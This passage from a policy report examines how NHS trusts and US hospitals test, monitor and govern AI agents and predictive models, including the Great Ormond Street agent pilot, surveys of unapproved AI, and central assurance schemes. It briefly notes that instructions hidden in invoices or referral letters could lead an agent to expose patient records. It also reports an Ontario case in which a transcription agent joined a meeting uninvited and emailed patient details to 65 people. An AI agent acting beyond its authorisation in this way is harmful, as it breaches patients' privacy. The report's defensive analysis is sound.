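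Microsoft also suggests using agents to handle freedom of information requests. A member of the public writes to the trust, the agent searches the trust's files for the answer, and somebody sends the reply. The agent would be reading a stranger's text, with access to internal documents, to write something that leaves the organisation. If it searched with a senior manager's permissions, it might find board papers or notes about individual staff. The trust would do better to give it a small collection of documents already cleared for release, and have a person approve each reply. The information governance team would have to assemble that collection and keep it up to date, and it is probably the team hoping to save time by using the agent.

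Microsoft says that Agent 365, its product for managing agents, will ensure that every agent is "fully secure" and follows the organisation's rules. This vendor claim is not evidence that anyone has reviewed an NHS agent. Management software may well make it easier to keep a register of agents and restrict their access, but it can only enforce rules that somebody at the trust has written.

The *M365 Copilot Pilot Acceptable Use Policy* at Sherwood Forest Hospitals, a general hospital trust in Nottinghamshire, tells staff to avoid sharing confidential information with Copilot, including anything that identifies a patient. But NHS England now expects medical secretaries to use Copilot to draft letters to patients, which is hard to do without naming the patient or the illness. Under the national DPIA, each trust decides whether to allow extra uses and writes a separate DPIA for each one. The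 Sherwood Forest policy covers how staff use an assistant, so a trust that wanted to build an agent would also need rules for what the agent can access and do.

### The programme at Great Ormond Street

Great Ormond Street is starting with a few agents and testing them before it relies on them. Hyland's *Great Ormond Street Hospital announces first-of-its-kind agentic AI programme* (2026) is dated 24 November, but the programme probably began around August, since it lasts 15 months and ends in October 2027.

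Robinson (2026) reports in *AWS, GOSH & Hyland Partner on Agentic AI Hospital Initiative* that NHS England provides funding for the programme, which is led by DRIVE, the hospital's data and innovation unit. Hyland, an American software company, is designing and building the system with the hospital's teams, and Amazon Web Services contributes cloud computing credits and technical guidance. The hospital's chief clinical information officer, Shankar Sridharan, is also NHS England's national clinical lead for AI, so he is well placed to pass on what the hospital learns, though he isn't an independent judge of it.

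The hospital will begin with administrative work. ICT&health's *NHS hospital explores the future of agentic AI* (2026) reports that one of the first two tasks is supplier reconciliation, in which an agent matches suppliers' statements with invoices and looks for discrepancies. Staff will continue to do the work by hand alongside the agent, so the hospital can compare the results before it considers using the agents more widely.

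This is a careful choice of task because a member of the finance staff provides an answer to check the agent against, and a mistake by the agent need not affect a payment or a patient. Matching invoices also requires much less access than approving them. The hypothetical procurement agent in the five countries' joint guidance caused damage because it could change contracts and approve payments.

Running an agent alongside staff mainly tests its accuracy and reliability. It does not test how the agent would respond to an attack, because ordinary invoices contain no hidden instructions. The hospital would have to test that separately, and invoices would suit such a test because they come from outside the hospital.

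Hyland also supplies AI Control Tower, the product that will oversee and audit the agents. A hospital can reasonably use a vendor's logs, but someone outside the vendor needs to check that they are complete. The hospital is working closely with the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. This should help it use patient data lawfully, but it does not replace an independent security test.

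### What a smaller hospital could not do

Great Ormond Street has spent eight years building up its DRIVE unit. According to Great Ormond Street Hospital's *8 years of advancing care through data and innovation* (2026), the unit now has a dedicated AI team and a secure environment for analysing patient data. It also led an evaluation of AI scribes across 17,000 consultations in London, and its staff have built their own AI tools. HTN cites the trust's statement that an internal audit of digital and AI capabilities at 22 trusts found Great Ormond Street "significantly ahead". This is the trust's own account, but Mistry of the King's Fund also named it among the hospitals that had benefited from investing in digital staff.

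A small general hospital could not easily copy the parallel testing. If its finance office spends 20 hours a month on supplier reconciliation, it would still spend those hours during the trial, plus time comparing the results and investigating differences. An office that wants an agent because it does not have those 20 hours has no time for the extra work either, and is more likely to switch the agent on and correct mistakes as they appear.

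The small hospital would also have less influence over the vendor. Hyland and AWS benefit from naming a famous hospital as a customer, so they have reason to give Great Ormond Street engineers, credits and attention. Telecompaper's *AWS signs collaboration agreement with Great Ormond Street Hospital* reports that the hospital and AWS have signed a wider agreement, building on an existing partnership. Even with all its staff, Great Ormond Street depends on these companies for expertise that, as Robinson notes, would be difficult and costly to develop alone. A district hospital is unlikely to get the same help at the same price.

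Smaller trusts could use the programme's results. If the hospital publishes its test cases, the agents' error rates and the exact permissions each agent needed, another finance office could start from those, though it would still have to check its own accounts and folders.

Hyland's chief executive, Jitesh Ghai, calls the programme a "blueprint" for other hospitals. The National Programme for IT similarly counted software as proven once a single NHS organisation was using it in one setting. A second trial at a hospital with no research unit would better test whether the approach can spread.

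The programme's timing also limits its usefulness. It ends in October 2027, a year after NHS England expected to have given Copilot to more than 500,000 staff. Trusts that build agents with Copilot Studio before the programme ends, including those with nobody to run their own trial, will not have Great Ormond Street's final results.

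## Richer and poorer hospitals in the United States, and unapproved agents in North America

None of the English studies compares how carefully richer and poorer trusts check AI, but American researchers have come closer to such a comparison. Hospitals across the United States report in a yearly survey which AI they use and whether they have tested it, and researchers can match the answers with each hospital's size, ownership and finances.

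Most of the American evidence is about predictive AI, which calculates scores such as a patient's risk of developing sepsis or missing an appointment. The survey covers whether hospitals tested these models for accuracy and bias, but not what a model can access or how somebody could attack it, so it measures a related check rather than security scrutiny itself. There is less evidence on agents, and it comes mainly from a security vendor's survey and a privacy breach at a Canadian hospital.

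### Accuracy and bias tests in 2023

Paige Nong, a health policy researcher at the University of Minnesota, and her colleagues analysed 2,425 hospitals' answers to the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Health Affairs, January 2025). According to the university's summary, *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025), 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias.

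A hospital tests a model's accuracy locally by running it on the hospital's own patients and comparing the predictions with what happened to them. It tests for bias by checking whether the model makes more mistakes for some groups than for others, such as more false alarms for patients of one race. A model that does well on the data its maker used can still do badly in a hospital with different patients.

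According to Healthcare Dive, the researchers found more testing at hospitals with high operating margins, which have more of their income left after running costs. Members of multi-hospital systems also tested more, as did hospitals that had developed their own models. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* quotes the researchers' explanation for this last pattern, that building a model and testing one take similar expertise. A hospital without data scientists has to buy its models, usually from the company that supplies its patient record system. It then has nobody who can test them, so in practice it relies on what the vendor says.

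The researchers suggested other reasons for skipping the tests besides cost and a lack of technical skill. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists three: hospitals may underestimate the possible harm, have no financial incentive to test, or believe that nobody requires it. These reasons could apply to a rich hospital as easily as to a poor one.

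Hospitals were also less likely to test models used for billing or outpatient follow-up than models used to predict risks for inpatients. The researchers thought hospitals might wrongly see administrative AI as safer. But administrative tools can also affect patients' care. At the University of California, San Francisco, clinicians examined a scheduling tool that used details such as ethnicity, financial class and body mass index to predict who would miss an appointment. The software double-booked those patients' slots, so if both patients came, each had less time with the clinician. The hospital decided instead to offer likely absentees flexible times, remote appointments and help with transport or childcare.

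### Adopting less and testing less

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), published by the federal government's health IT office, shows that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI connected to their patient records in 2024, up from 66% the year before. Small, rural, independent and government-owned hospitals were less likely to use it, as were critical access hospitals, which have fewer than 25 beds and are at least 35 miles from the next hospital.

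The table shows the 2024 results. The last three columns cover only hospitals that used predictive AI.

| Type of hospital | Used predictive AI | Tested for accuracy | Tested for bias | Monitored after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Member of a hospital system | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Critical access | 50% | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| All except critical access | 80% | 74% | 60% | 61% |
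| Rural | 56% | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| Urban | 81% | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Government-owned | 44% | 53% | 43% | 48% |
| Non-profit | 80% | 72% | 55% | 56% |
| For-profit | 69% | 83% | 83% | 81% |

The testing figures fit the national averages for hospitals that had tested most or all of their models, so they appear to count only those hospitals. In 2024, 71% of hospitals with predictive AI had tested most or all of their models for accuracy, and 82% had tested at least some. The 61% that Nong and her colleagues report for 2023 is probably based on the stricter measure too, so some of the other 39% may have tested some of their models.

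Independent hospitals were less than half as likely as system members to use predictive AI, but those that used it were much less likely to test it. These differences nearly cancel out, so the two groups had similar shares of hospitals using predictive AI without reporting that they had tested most of their models for accuracy. Of every 100 independent hospitals, about 37 used predictive AI, including 22 that didn't report this testing. Of every 100 system members, 86 used it, including 21 that didn't report this testing. The share using it without reporting this testing was also about 21 in 100 for both critical access hospitals and all other hospitals.

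By this rough calculation, untested AI was no more common in the hospitals that tested least, because so many of them had no predictive AI. Of every 100 system hospitals, 33 had models that were mostly untested for bias, compared with 26 of every 100 independent hospitals. Among hospitals that used predictive AI, however, patients at independent hospitals were still less well protected than those at system hospitals.

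Nong told the Association of Health Care Journalists that her team wanted to find out whether the divide between well-resourced and under-resourced hospitals was growing. The gap in predictive AI adoption between health system members and independent hospitals barely changed, from 50 percentage points in 2023 to 49 in 2024. The gap in accuracy testing widened from 22 points to 35, as the share of hospitals that tested rose from 66% to 76% among system members and fell from 44% to 41% among independents. The fall may be due to chance, since only about 170 of the independent hospitals that responded in 2024 used predictive AI, but there is no sign that independents were catching up.

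### How far shortage explains the gap

Besides money, a health system can provide its hospitals with a central team to test models, whereas an independent hospital has to find its own tester or go without testing. The survey asks whether models "have been evaluated using data from your hospital or health system", so every hospital in a system may be able to answer yes after the central team tests a model once. This could explain why for-profit hospitals, many of which belong to large chains, report the most testing of any group in the table.

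Testing also varied by record system supplier. Among hospitals that used predictive AI, 80% of those that bought their record system from Epic, the market leader, tested most of their models for accuracy, compared with 52% of those that used other suppliers. Epic's customers may be richer on average, or Epic may make testing easier, but the simple percentages cannot distinguish between these explanations.

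Nong and her colleagues looked at operating margins, which makes their study the most direct test of whether money matters. But a margin is a poor measure of local capacity. A hospital can make a surplus by leaving IT posts empty, and one that loses money may still have a good data team. The survey does not count IT or security staff. A link between margins and testing also would not prove that one caused the other, because good managers might produce both.

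The answers also depend on the knowledge of one person at each hospital, usually the chief information officer. In 2024, respondents at 15% of hospitals with predictive AI did not know whether anyone had tested it for accuracy, and respondents at 21% did not know whether anyone had tested it for bias. About half of all hospitals replied. Chang and colleagues weighted the results to correct for differences in size, ownership and region, but that would not account for hospitals whose IT staff were too busy to fill in the form.

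Only 41% of hospitals with predictive AI named IT staff among the people accountable for evaluating it, compared with 66% that named a special committee and 60% that named heads of department. A committee of clinicians may be the right group to judge a sepsis score, but it is less likely to ask security questions, such as which account the software uses or who reads its logs.

Even with these limits, the American figures are better evidence than the English ones. In the English figures, the median organisation had full safety documents for about a quarter of its tools, but nobody compared rich trusts with poor ones. The American figures suggest that a lack of money and skill delays adoption and weakens the checks that follow it.

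### Generative AI in 2024 and 2025

Some hospitals may adopt late because they are careful. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, found that 32% of 2,174 hospitals in the 2024 survey already used generative AI connected to their patient records, and another 25% planned to within a year. They compared these two groups on whether they had checked most of their predictive models for accuracy and bias and monitored them after launch.

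After adjusting for differences such as size, ownership and margin, hospitals that did all three checks were 12.1 percentage points less likely to be using generative AI than hospitals that did only one. Everson and colleagues think the hospitals that did all three could have started but wanted stronger evidence first. Hospitals that did none of the checks were also slower to start than those that did one, perhaps because they had little experience with AI. A late start can therefore mean that a hospital is checking thoroughly or that it has nobody to do the checking.

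Many early adopters had weak testing. Based on the published percentages, roughly a quarter of the hospitals that used both predictive and generative AI had not put most of their predictive models through any of the three checks. This is evidence about their testing habits but not about the generative tools, which the survey did not ask them to evaluate.

Adoption has since exceeded the hospitals' plans. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) report in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025. That figure includes tools with no connection to the patient record. The figure comparable with 2024 is 61%, which is still nearly twice the 2024 level. AI scribes were the most common use, at 73% of hospitals.

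The same paper has the newest estimates of how resources affect adoption, after adjusting for the other characteristics the researchers measured:

| Characteristic | Effect on using predictive AI | Effect on using generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Member of a hospital system | +24.4 points | +16.3 points |
| Uses Epic's record system | +21.0 points | +20.2 points |
| Operating margin in the top fifth | +12.9 points | +10.6 points |
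| In one of the most deprived fifth of areas | −6.0 points | −5.5 points |
| Critical access hospital | −8.2 points | −3.1 points (not statistically significant) |

Richer hospitals were still ahead in 2025, but critical access hospitals, which trailed on predictive AI, had no clear disadvantage in generative AI. Richwine and colleagues attribute this to scribes and office tools, which hospitals see as low-risk and which don't need data to be as well organised. A scribe company can also sell to a remote hospital with no data scientists. The researchers caution that most of the differences between the two columns are small enough to be due to chance.

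Slow adoption had limited how much untested AI short-staffed hospitals used. That protection weakens if they now buy generative tools almost as readily as other hospitals. Richwine and colleagues give no figures on testing, so it is unclear whether small hospitals' checks have increased along with their use of AI.

### What the Imprivata survey found about agents

The hospital association did not ask about AI agents. The largest survey to cover them comes from Imprivata, an American company that sells software that controls who can log in to hospital systems. It hired the research firm Vanson Bourne to question 250 American health leaders responsible for identity security or AI strategy, and published the results on 15 September 2026.

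Pennic (2026) reports in *Imprivata Report Reveals 72% of Healthcare Organizations Run Unapproved AI* that 28% of the organisations had agents in live use. Another 44% were running pilots or trials, and 21% planned to deploy agents within a year. In 72% of organisations, staff deployed AI tools or agents without formal IT approval "at least occasionally".

TechTarget's *Shadow AI prevalent, as 72% of health orgs deploy without IT approval* (2026) applies the 72% figure to agents alone, but the survey combined agents with other AI tools. An organisation would count if a single department had once started using an unapproved chatbot. As Brinsa (2026) points out in *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors*, the figure does not mean that 72% of deployments lacked approval, and the survey does not connect any deployment to an incident.

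The answers about logins are more informative because they describe how hospitals have set up their agents. In clinical work, 35% of the organisations ran agents under an identity delegated by a clinician, 46% used a mixture of delegated identities and separate service accounts, and 16% used service accounts alone. Delegated identities go against the five countries' joint guidance, which recommends that each agent have its own identity. A doctor's access rights also cover far more than an agent needs to book an appointment.

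Hospitals may be doing this partly to save their IT teams work. But the survey did not cover their reasons, and a well-staffed hospital might do the same because its record system offers nothing better.

Still, 86% of the leaders believed they could fully control what their agents did. Only 17% thought their existing systems for managing identities would be adequate without changes, so some of the 86% may have been counting on changes they had not yet made.

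Of three leadership arrangements Brinsa compares, unapproved deployment was most common where a chief AI officer oversaw AI strategy, at 73%, compared with 54% under a chief information officer and 44% under a chief information security officer. Chief AI officers may detect more of the unapproved tools already in use. The three figures are also hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 72%, unless chief AI officers oversaw AI at nearly all the organisations or those with other arrangements had even higher rates.

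Imprivata benefits if hospitals worry about agents' logins, and its report ends by promoting its product. Brinsa, who reviewed the method, found no interview dates, no response rate and no account of how Vanson Bourne recruited participants. Neither he nor the press coverage mentions a comparison between richer and poorer organisations. Imprivata recorded each organisation's type and number of beds, so it could at least compare large hospitals with small ones. Until it does, the survey shows that unapproved use is widespread but not whether staff shortages make it worse.

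### Tools that nobody submits for review

Other companies that sell to hospitals have also found unapproved use. Wolters Kluwer (2026), which publishes medical reference software, surveyed health professionals and administrators and found that 40% had come across an unauthorised AI tool at work and nearly 20% had used one. The 40% figure is well below Imprivata's 72%, but Imprivata asked leaders about their whole organisation, and one nurse or manager sees only part of it.

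Paubox, which sells secure email to health organisations, surveyed 151 health leaders about software that staff build with AI coding assistants. *Healthcare can't govern the AI tools it hasn't found yet* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that nearly nine in ten said security or compliance staff always or usually reviewed such code before it handled live patient data. Yet 70% had found an AI-built tool handling patient data without IT or security knowing. The tools were scripts, automations and links between systems, so most were probably not agents, but staff could build a simple agent in the same way.

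Both answers can be true of the same hospital, because reviewers see only what somebody submits. More reviewers might shorten the queue, giving staff less reason to avoid it, but they would not catch a script that a ward manager wrote and never thought to mention. To find that script, the hospital needs someone to search its network and accounts for unknown software, which is separate work from reviewing purchases.

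In the United States, such a search is also part of meeting a legal duty. The federal privacy law HIPAA requires hospitals to analyse risks to the electronic health information they hold. Paula Stannard, who directs the office that enforces the law, said that organisations which do not know their threats and weaknesses "will often learn the hard way". A risk analysis is incomplete if it leaves out a tool the hospital does not know about.

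### The meeting agent in Ontario

In September 2024 an AI tool recorded doctors at an Ontario hospital discussing seven patients. The hospital had never approved the tool. The fullest account is *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025), a letter to the hospital from the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario. The letter, which does not name the hospital, sets out what the hospital had reported and recommends further steps.

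The tool belonged to a doctor who had left the hospital in June 2023. While he worked there, he had violated hospital policy by using a personal email address for a regular online meeting about liver patients. The meeting's organiser did not take him off the invitation when he left, so it stayed in his personal calendar for more than a year. In September 2024 he installed Otter.ai, a transcription tool that can read its user's calendar and join meetings, on his own device.

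On 23 September the tool followed the link in the calendar, joined the meeting and recorded it without notice. It then emailed a summary, with access to the full transcript, to the 65 people on the invitation. The text included patients' names, diagnoses and treatment. Of the 65, 53 later confirmed that they had deleted the email or never received it, and the other 12 seemed to have left the hospital. It is unknown how many people read the email.

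In *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach*, the law professor Teresa Scassa treats the tool as an agent. The doctor no longer attended the meetings, but "his AI agent did". The tool had a narrow range of actions and nothing suggests that it made complicated plans, but it found the meeting, joined it, wrote the summary and sent it out without anybody directing each step.

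The hospital learned of the recording because the tool emailed the summary. It might never have known if the tool had only saved the transcript to the doctor's account. The hospital reported the breach to the commissioner on 17 December, 85 days after the meeting, and wrote the same day to the five patients who were still alive.

A better review of AI purchases would not have prevented this, because the hospital had not bought the tool and the person who used it no longer worked there. Someone had to remove a former staff member from an invitation, and someone in the meeting had to notice an unfamiliar participant. Both tasks take minutes and require no knowledge of AI, but a hospital has to do them for every departure and every meeting. The letter contains nothing about staffing, so the case is not evidence that a shortage caused the breach.

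Some of the hospital's remedies would not have stopped the tool either. The hospital configured its firewall to block Otter.ai and similar tools for people on site, but this one belonged to someone outside the hospital. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario recommended that the hospital require an online "lobby" for every meeting about patients, so that the host must admit each participant. It also recommended an audit of how the hospital removes the access of people who leave, including their calendar invitations.

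The hospital asked the former doctor to have Otter.ai delete the recording, but he did not reply. More than a year after the meeting, the commissioner's office told the hospital to send its own request to the company. By then the hospital had an AI governance committee and new rules against unapproved tools. The doctor's privacy training in 2021 and 2022 had included nothing about AI.

### Rural hospitals and federal money

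Rural hospitals have most of the traits associated with weak testing in the American surveys, since many are small and some are independent. In *Health care's emerging risk*, Bettelheim (2026) writes that rural hospitals with tight budgets and overworked staff may need AI the most but could also be especially vulnerable. This is his judgement, and he gives no figures for attacks or failures involving agents at these hospitals.

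Federal money may now speed up adoption at rural hospitals. Bettelheim reports that states are spending rural health funds from the 2025 budget law to deploy more AI, and that Utah and Missouri are also working on risk management and security training. Richwine and colleagues mention the federal Rural Health Transformation Program as a way for critical access and other rural hospitals to become better able to use AI.

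In 2024, 50% of critical access hospitals used predictive AI, compared with 80% of other hospitals. Of the critical access hospitals using it, 59% tested most of their models for accuracy. If adoption rose to 80% and the testing rate stayed the same, the share of all critical access hospitals using predictive AI without testing most of their models would rise from about 21% to 33%. Agents would need permissions, logs and monitoring in addition to these tests.

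Security training should help with some of this. A hospital's IT manager could learn to refuse an agent that requests a doctor's full access, and a nurse could learn to remove an unknown note-taker from a meeting. But training does not give them more time. If a state pays for the software and the course but not for staff time afterwards, a small hospital may be running an agent whose logs the trained manager is too busy to read.

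## What central assurance could take over from short-staffed institutions

A small hospital whose only trained manager is too busy to read an agent's logs might be able to hand part of the work to a national or regional body. In central assurance, such a body does the checking, monitoring or certification once for many institutions. Britain already has several of these services for conventional IT security, but only its scheme for testing AI agents, in place since December 2025, deals with agents directly. The main proposals for reform come from research on clinical safety.

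### Which tasks can move

A national body can answer a security question on behalf of hospitals if the answer is the same for all of them. For example, a supplier usually stores data in the same way for all its customers, so one competent reviewer can find out how it does so for every hospital. The clinics that an agent may book for differ between hospitals, so each hospital would still need to check those itself.

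| Task | Where it can be done | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the product | Once nationally, plus a short local trial | Specialists can attack the agent with hidden instructions, which few trusts could do. Only a local trial shows how it works with a trust's own systems. |
| Reviewing supplier security | Once nationally | The supplier's staff, servers and contracts with other companies are largely the same for every customer. |
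| Setting permissions | Only locally, from a national template | Each hospital has its own accounts, folders and clinic diaries. |
| Training staff | National material, with regional or local teaching | The general risks are the same everywhere, but staff also need to know who approves the agent's actions in their own department. |
| Monitoring | Regionally or nationally for signs of attack, locally for the agent's work | A shared centre can watch all night. Only the department knows whether the agent had a reason to open a particular record. |
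| Responding to incidents | Regional specialists, local decisions | A trust seldom needs forensic experts, but its own clinicians have to decide which services can run without a system. |
| Withdrawing the tool | A national order, a local switch-off | One body can warn every user at once. Each trust then has to disconnect the agent and find people to do its work. |

Setting an agent's permissions is the hardest task to centralise, and it does the most to limit the damage from an error or an attack. National reviewers could publish the smallest set of permissions with which the agent worked in their tests, but someone with administrator access to the trust's own systems would still have to apply them and find out what stops working.

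In general practice, a regional team could do the local setup instead of the practice manager. Nearly all GPs use one of two record systems, so the team could set up the same agent in much the same way for 50 practices. That would suit a small practice better than a national template that nobody there knows how to use.

### The hours for one agent

Suppose 200 trusts want the same referral agent. NHS England's *Data quality* gives the actual number of trusts in England as 205. If each trust spends 60 hours on its own review, the total is 12,000 hours. If a national team spends 300 hours reviewing the product and each trust spends 15 hours reviewing its own set-up, the total is 3,300 hours. At 1,600 working hours a year, this would reduce the work from seven and a half years of one person's time to about two.

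These hours are assumptions, and the saving depends on some of them much more than on others.

| Case | Separate reviews | Central review plus local work | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 12,000 | 3,300 | 8,700 |
| The central review takes 1,000 hours | 12,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| The local work takes 40 hours per trust | 12,000 | 8,300 | 3,700 |
| Only seven trusts want the agent | 420 | 405 | 15 |

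More than tripling the central work hardly affects the total hours, so there is little reason to limit it. Local work affects the total far more because 200 trusts have to do it. A central review saves at least as many hours as it takes once seven trusts want the same product, so a regional group could sensibly do one without waiting for a national body.

A trust might spend five of the 15 local hours setting up the agent's login and permissions, four considering what could go wrong in its own clinics, three training staff and naming the people responsible, and three testing the logs and the off switch. A trust that could not find 60 hours may be able to find 15, but some trusts will not.

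If 50 of the 200 trusts skip the local work, they save 750 hours. From outside they look like the other 150, since all 200 use a product that passed the national review. But at some of the 50, the agent may use a clerk's login or an account that can open every record in the trust. The national team tested the agent when it had its own login and narrow access rights, so the team's conclusions do not apply at those trusts. An instruction hidden in a referral letter might expose thousands of records there, while doing nothing at a trust that had restricted the agent. In the chest-scan programme, it took a local assessment to discover that one trust could not limit the software to trained staff.

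The opposite failure is that every trust does its 15 hours but the national team has missed a flaw in the agent. Local staff would probably not find it, because they would be checking their own accounts and clinics. Suppose the national review has an 80% chance of finding the flaw and a single trust's 60-hour review has a 30% chance. About 140 of the 200 trusts would miss it if each did its own review. If they relied on the national review instead, there would be a 20% chance that all 200 missed it, an average of 40.

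The central review does better on average, but its bad outcome is much worse. The average also leaves out a benefit of separate reviews, which is that about 60 trusts would find the flaw and any of them could warn the rest. That only helps if trusts share what they find, and in the chest-scan programme they struggled even to accept each other's forms. Separate reviews may also miss the same flaws, since most would rely on the same documents from the supplier.

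### National monitoring and the new DSPT

Since WannaCry, national bodies have built a security operations centre that monitors NHS systems for signs of attack, and they expect trusts to respond to the most serious alerts. This work suits a central team because the same malicious program looks much the same in every hospital. Central monitoring is less suited to agents. If an agent opens records it has permission but no reason to open, a national analyst would see an authorised account doing what its settings allow.

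NHS England also offers trusts and ICBs a centrally funded assessment, according to its *Cyber Assurance Service*. The assessment includes an IT health check and ends with a report on what to improve and how urgently. This gives a trust that can't afford outside testers an expert opinion, but the trust still has to make the improvements itself, which was also the problem with the inspections before WannaCry.

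The DSPT, the yearly security self-assessment, has become more demanding. In September 2024 NHS England rebuilt it for trusts and ICBs around the Cyber Assessment Framework, which the NCSC designed for organisations that provide essential services. NHS England's *Data Security and Protection Toolkit 2024-25 for large NHS Organisations* sets out 47 outcomes, each with an expected level of achievement. There are three possible results:

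- "Standards Met" means that the organisation has reached the expected level for every outcome.
- "Approaching Standards" means that it has fallen short but has agreed an improvement plan.
- "Standards Not Met" means that it has fallen short and has no agreed plan.

A plan must be "timebound, credible, and sufficiently resourced", and NHS England monitors whether the organisation carries it out. The resourcing condition is hard to meet for a trust that fell short because it lacked staff. The middle category ranges from trusts with one late project to trusts with serious weaknesses and a good plan for fixing them.

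The toolkit no longer relies only on a trust's assessment of itself. NHS England's *Guide for CAF aligned DSPT independent assessors* calls for assessors to judge both the organisation's overall risk and the accuracy of its self-assessment. The second judgement addresses a known problem, because trusts tended to overrate their readiness before WannaCry. Organisations that don't submit a return may face enforcement, including fines, under NHS England's *Data Security and Protection Toolkit*.

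The published results are limited. NHS England did not display the 2024–25 status of large organisations during July 2025, the month after the deadline. Its news page for the toolkit gives instructions for improvement plans in both 2024–25 and 2025–26, but not the number of organisations that needed one. The instructions for 2025–26 suggest that NHS England still expected some trusts to fall short that year.

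HTN's *University Hospitals of Liverpool Group significant progress on DSPT requirements* reports that Liverpool University Hospitals met the standard for 38 of 41 outcomes. The trust's internal audit still produced an improvement plan for suppliers, logins and access rights, and handling software weaknesses. A trust introducing an agent would rely on all three, so even a good overall score can leave work to do in the areas that matter most for agents. This account covers one large trust and comes from its own board.

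In 2026 NHS England wrote to the boards of trusts and ICBs about the areas with the greatest effect on security. Its *Board and executive assurance* lists seven: knowing what equipment and software the organisation has, managing suppliers, controlling access, fixing weaknesses, keeping backups, monitoring, and responding to incidents. Some of the detailed requirements would apply well to an AI agent. Organisations must identify every user and service uniquely, and review access rights at least every quarter and whenever somebody changes role. A trust that followed these rules would give its agent a separate login and review the agent's permissions at least four times a year.

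The trust remains responsible for all seven, although national and regional bodies can help. The same letter strongly recommends that each organisation appoint an executive responsible for cyber security, a post that Ireland's HSE lacked in 2021. NHS England also planned new national policies, starting in September 2026, on login checks, high-severity alerts and the software that detects attacks on individual computers. It will tighten the DSPT every year until 2030 and expects trusts to invest more each year to keep up. A security team that stays the same size will have less time to examine new tools.

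### Scotland's shared security operations centre

NHS Scotland has gone further in pooling its monitoring. O'Sullivan reports that its security operations centre, delivered by the company Systal, provides round-the-clock incident response for the service's equipment, infrastructure and patient data.

The main reason to share such a centre is that it would need far fewer analysts. There are 168 hours in a week, so keeping one analyst on duty at all times takes about four and a half full-time staff, before allowing for holidays and sickness. If 200 trusts each did this, they would need around 1,000 analysts. A shared centre with 40 or 50 could have several on duty at once, including specialists in different kinds of attack.

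It is harder to tell how well the Scottish centre works. O'Sullivan (2026) reports in *National Cyber Security Centre warns of AI-powered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* that attackers threatened to release three terabytes of data from NHS Dumfries and Galloway in 2024 and later published stolen files, some containing confidential patient information. This shows what was at stake for a Scottish health board, but it would be unfair to count the attack against the centre without knowing what its analysts could see at the time. A fair test would need figures on how many attacks the centre caught, how quickly, and how often the boards acted on its warnings.

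Round-the-clock staffing is no guarantee with agents either, as the Medicare incident in Australia showed.

Scottish councils have taken a looser approach. O'Sullivan reports that their joint procurement agency set up a £13 million framework last year through which all 32 councils can buy security monitoring. This should spare each council from running its own tender. A council still has to decide to buy the service and have someone available to respond when the monitoring company calls.

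### New law and new money

NHS trusts already have legal cyber security duties under the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would strengthen those rules and extend them to more suppliers, but it was not yet law at the start of December 2026. According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), the House of Commons considered changes from the House of Lords on 24 November, and the Lords were due to take up the Bill again on 7 December.

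Regulated organisations would have to report a significant incident within 24 hours of learning of it and send a fuller report within 72 hours. Reportable incidents would include some that had threatened a system's security but not yet disrupted a service. Digital Health's *Cyber Security Bill introduced to Parliament to help protect NHS* adds that the technology secretary would gain a power to order particular security measures, which could apply to a regulator or directly to a trust.

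The duties on suppliers could help short-staffed hospitals most. Data centres, companies that manage other organisations' IT, and certain digital services would have to work out which customers an incident had probably harmed and tell them, as Business Quarter explains. At present a hospital may depend on a supplier's goodwill, or on a clause in a contract that nobody negotiated, to find out about an incident. But a company that sells an AI agent might not belong to any of these groups, so a trust should still put a deadline for notification in the contract. The trust also needs staff to read the notices, including those that arrive outside working hours.

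The government has added to the Bill as concern about AI has grown. In August 2026 it floated a ban on buying from risky vendors, according to Woollacott (2026), in *UK gov floats new essential services measures*. Such a ban would be a strong form of central assurance, because a hospital would not have to judge the vendor itself. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports another amendment, from 19 October, meant to help the government understand how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats. The details will come in later regulations, after consultation with industry.

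*British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026) reports that the House of Lords National Resilience Committee considers the Bill too narrow and calls for wider regulation and for regulators with enough resources to enforce it. Those resources matter for hospitals because a regulator short of specialists has to take a trust's word, just as a short-staffed trust takes a vendor's. Martin also notes criticism that the Bill leaves out most of the public sector, though it does cover trusts.

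New money is going mainly to national technology. In October, the government announced £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a project to build AI agents that detect and respond to attacks, and £70 million for the National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability (NERV) Centre, which will look for weaknesses across critical infrastructure and the economy. *UK's £130M cybersecurity push faces a readiness problem* (Galbraith, 2026) argues that the two programmes will depend on execution as well as technology. Hospitals, for example, will need engineers to fix the weaknesses NERV finds in their systems.

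### The TrustX badge for agents

TrustX Health is the closest Britain has to central testing of agents for health care. Four organisations launched it on 9 December 2025: Health Innovation Kent Surrey Sussex (one of 15 regional networks that spread new ideas in the NHS), a University of Cambridge laboratory, the King's Fund and the Responsible AI Institute, an American non-profit. The Responsible AI Institute's *New national Agentic AI initiative launched for health and care* (2025) describes a "trusted AI technology" badge for agents that pass independent verification. Agents would need further checks to keep the badge as they change.

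The partners also planned an open-source score for agents, tests in real workplaces, and help for organisations in deciding which problems suit an agent. They would begin with non-clinical tasks, and early work was already under way at Sussex Partnership, a mental health trust. A short-staffed trust lacks much of this. Its finance manager could not test how an agent behaves over thousands of invoices, but could look up the agent's score in a few minutes.

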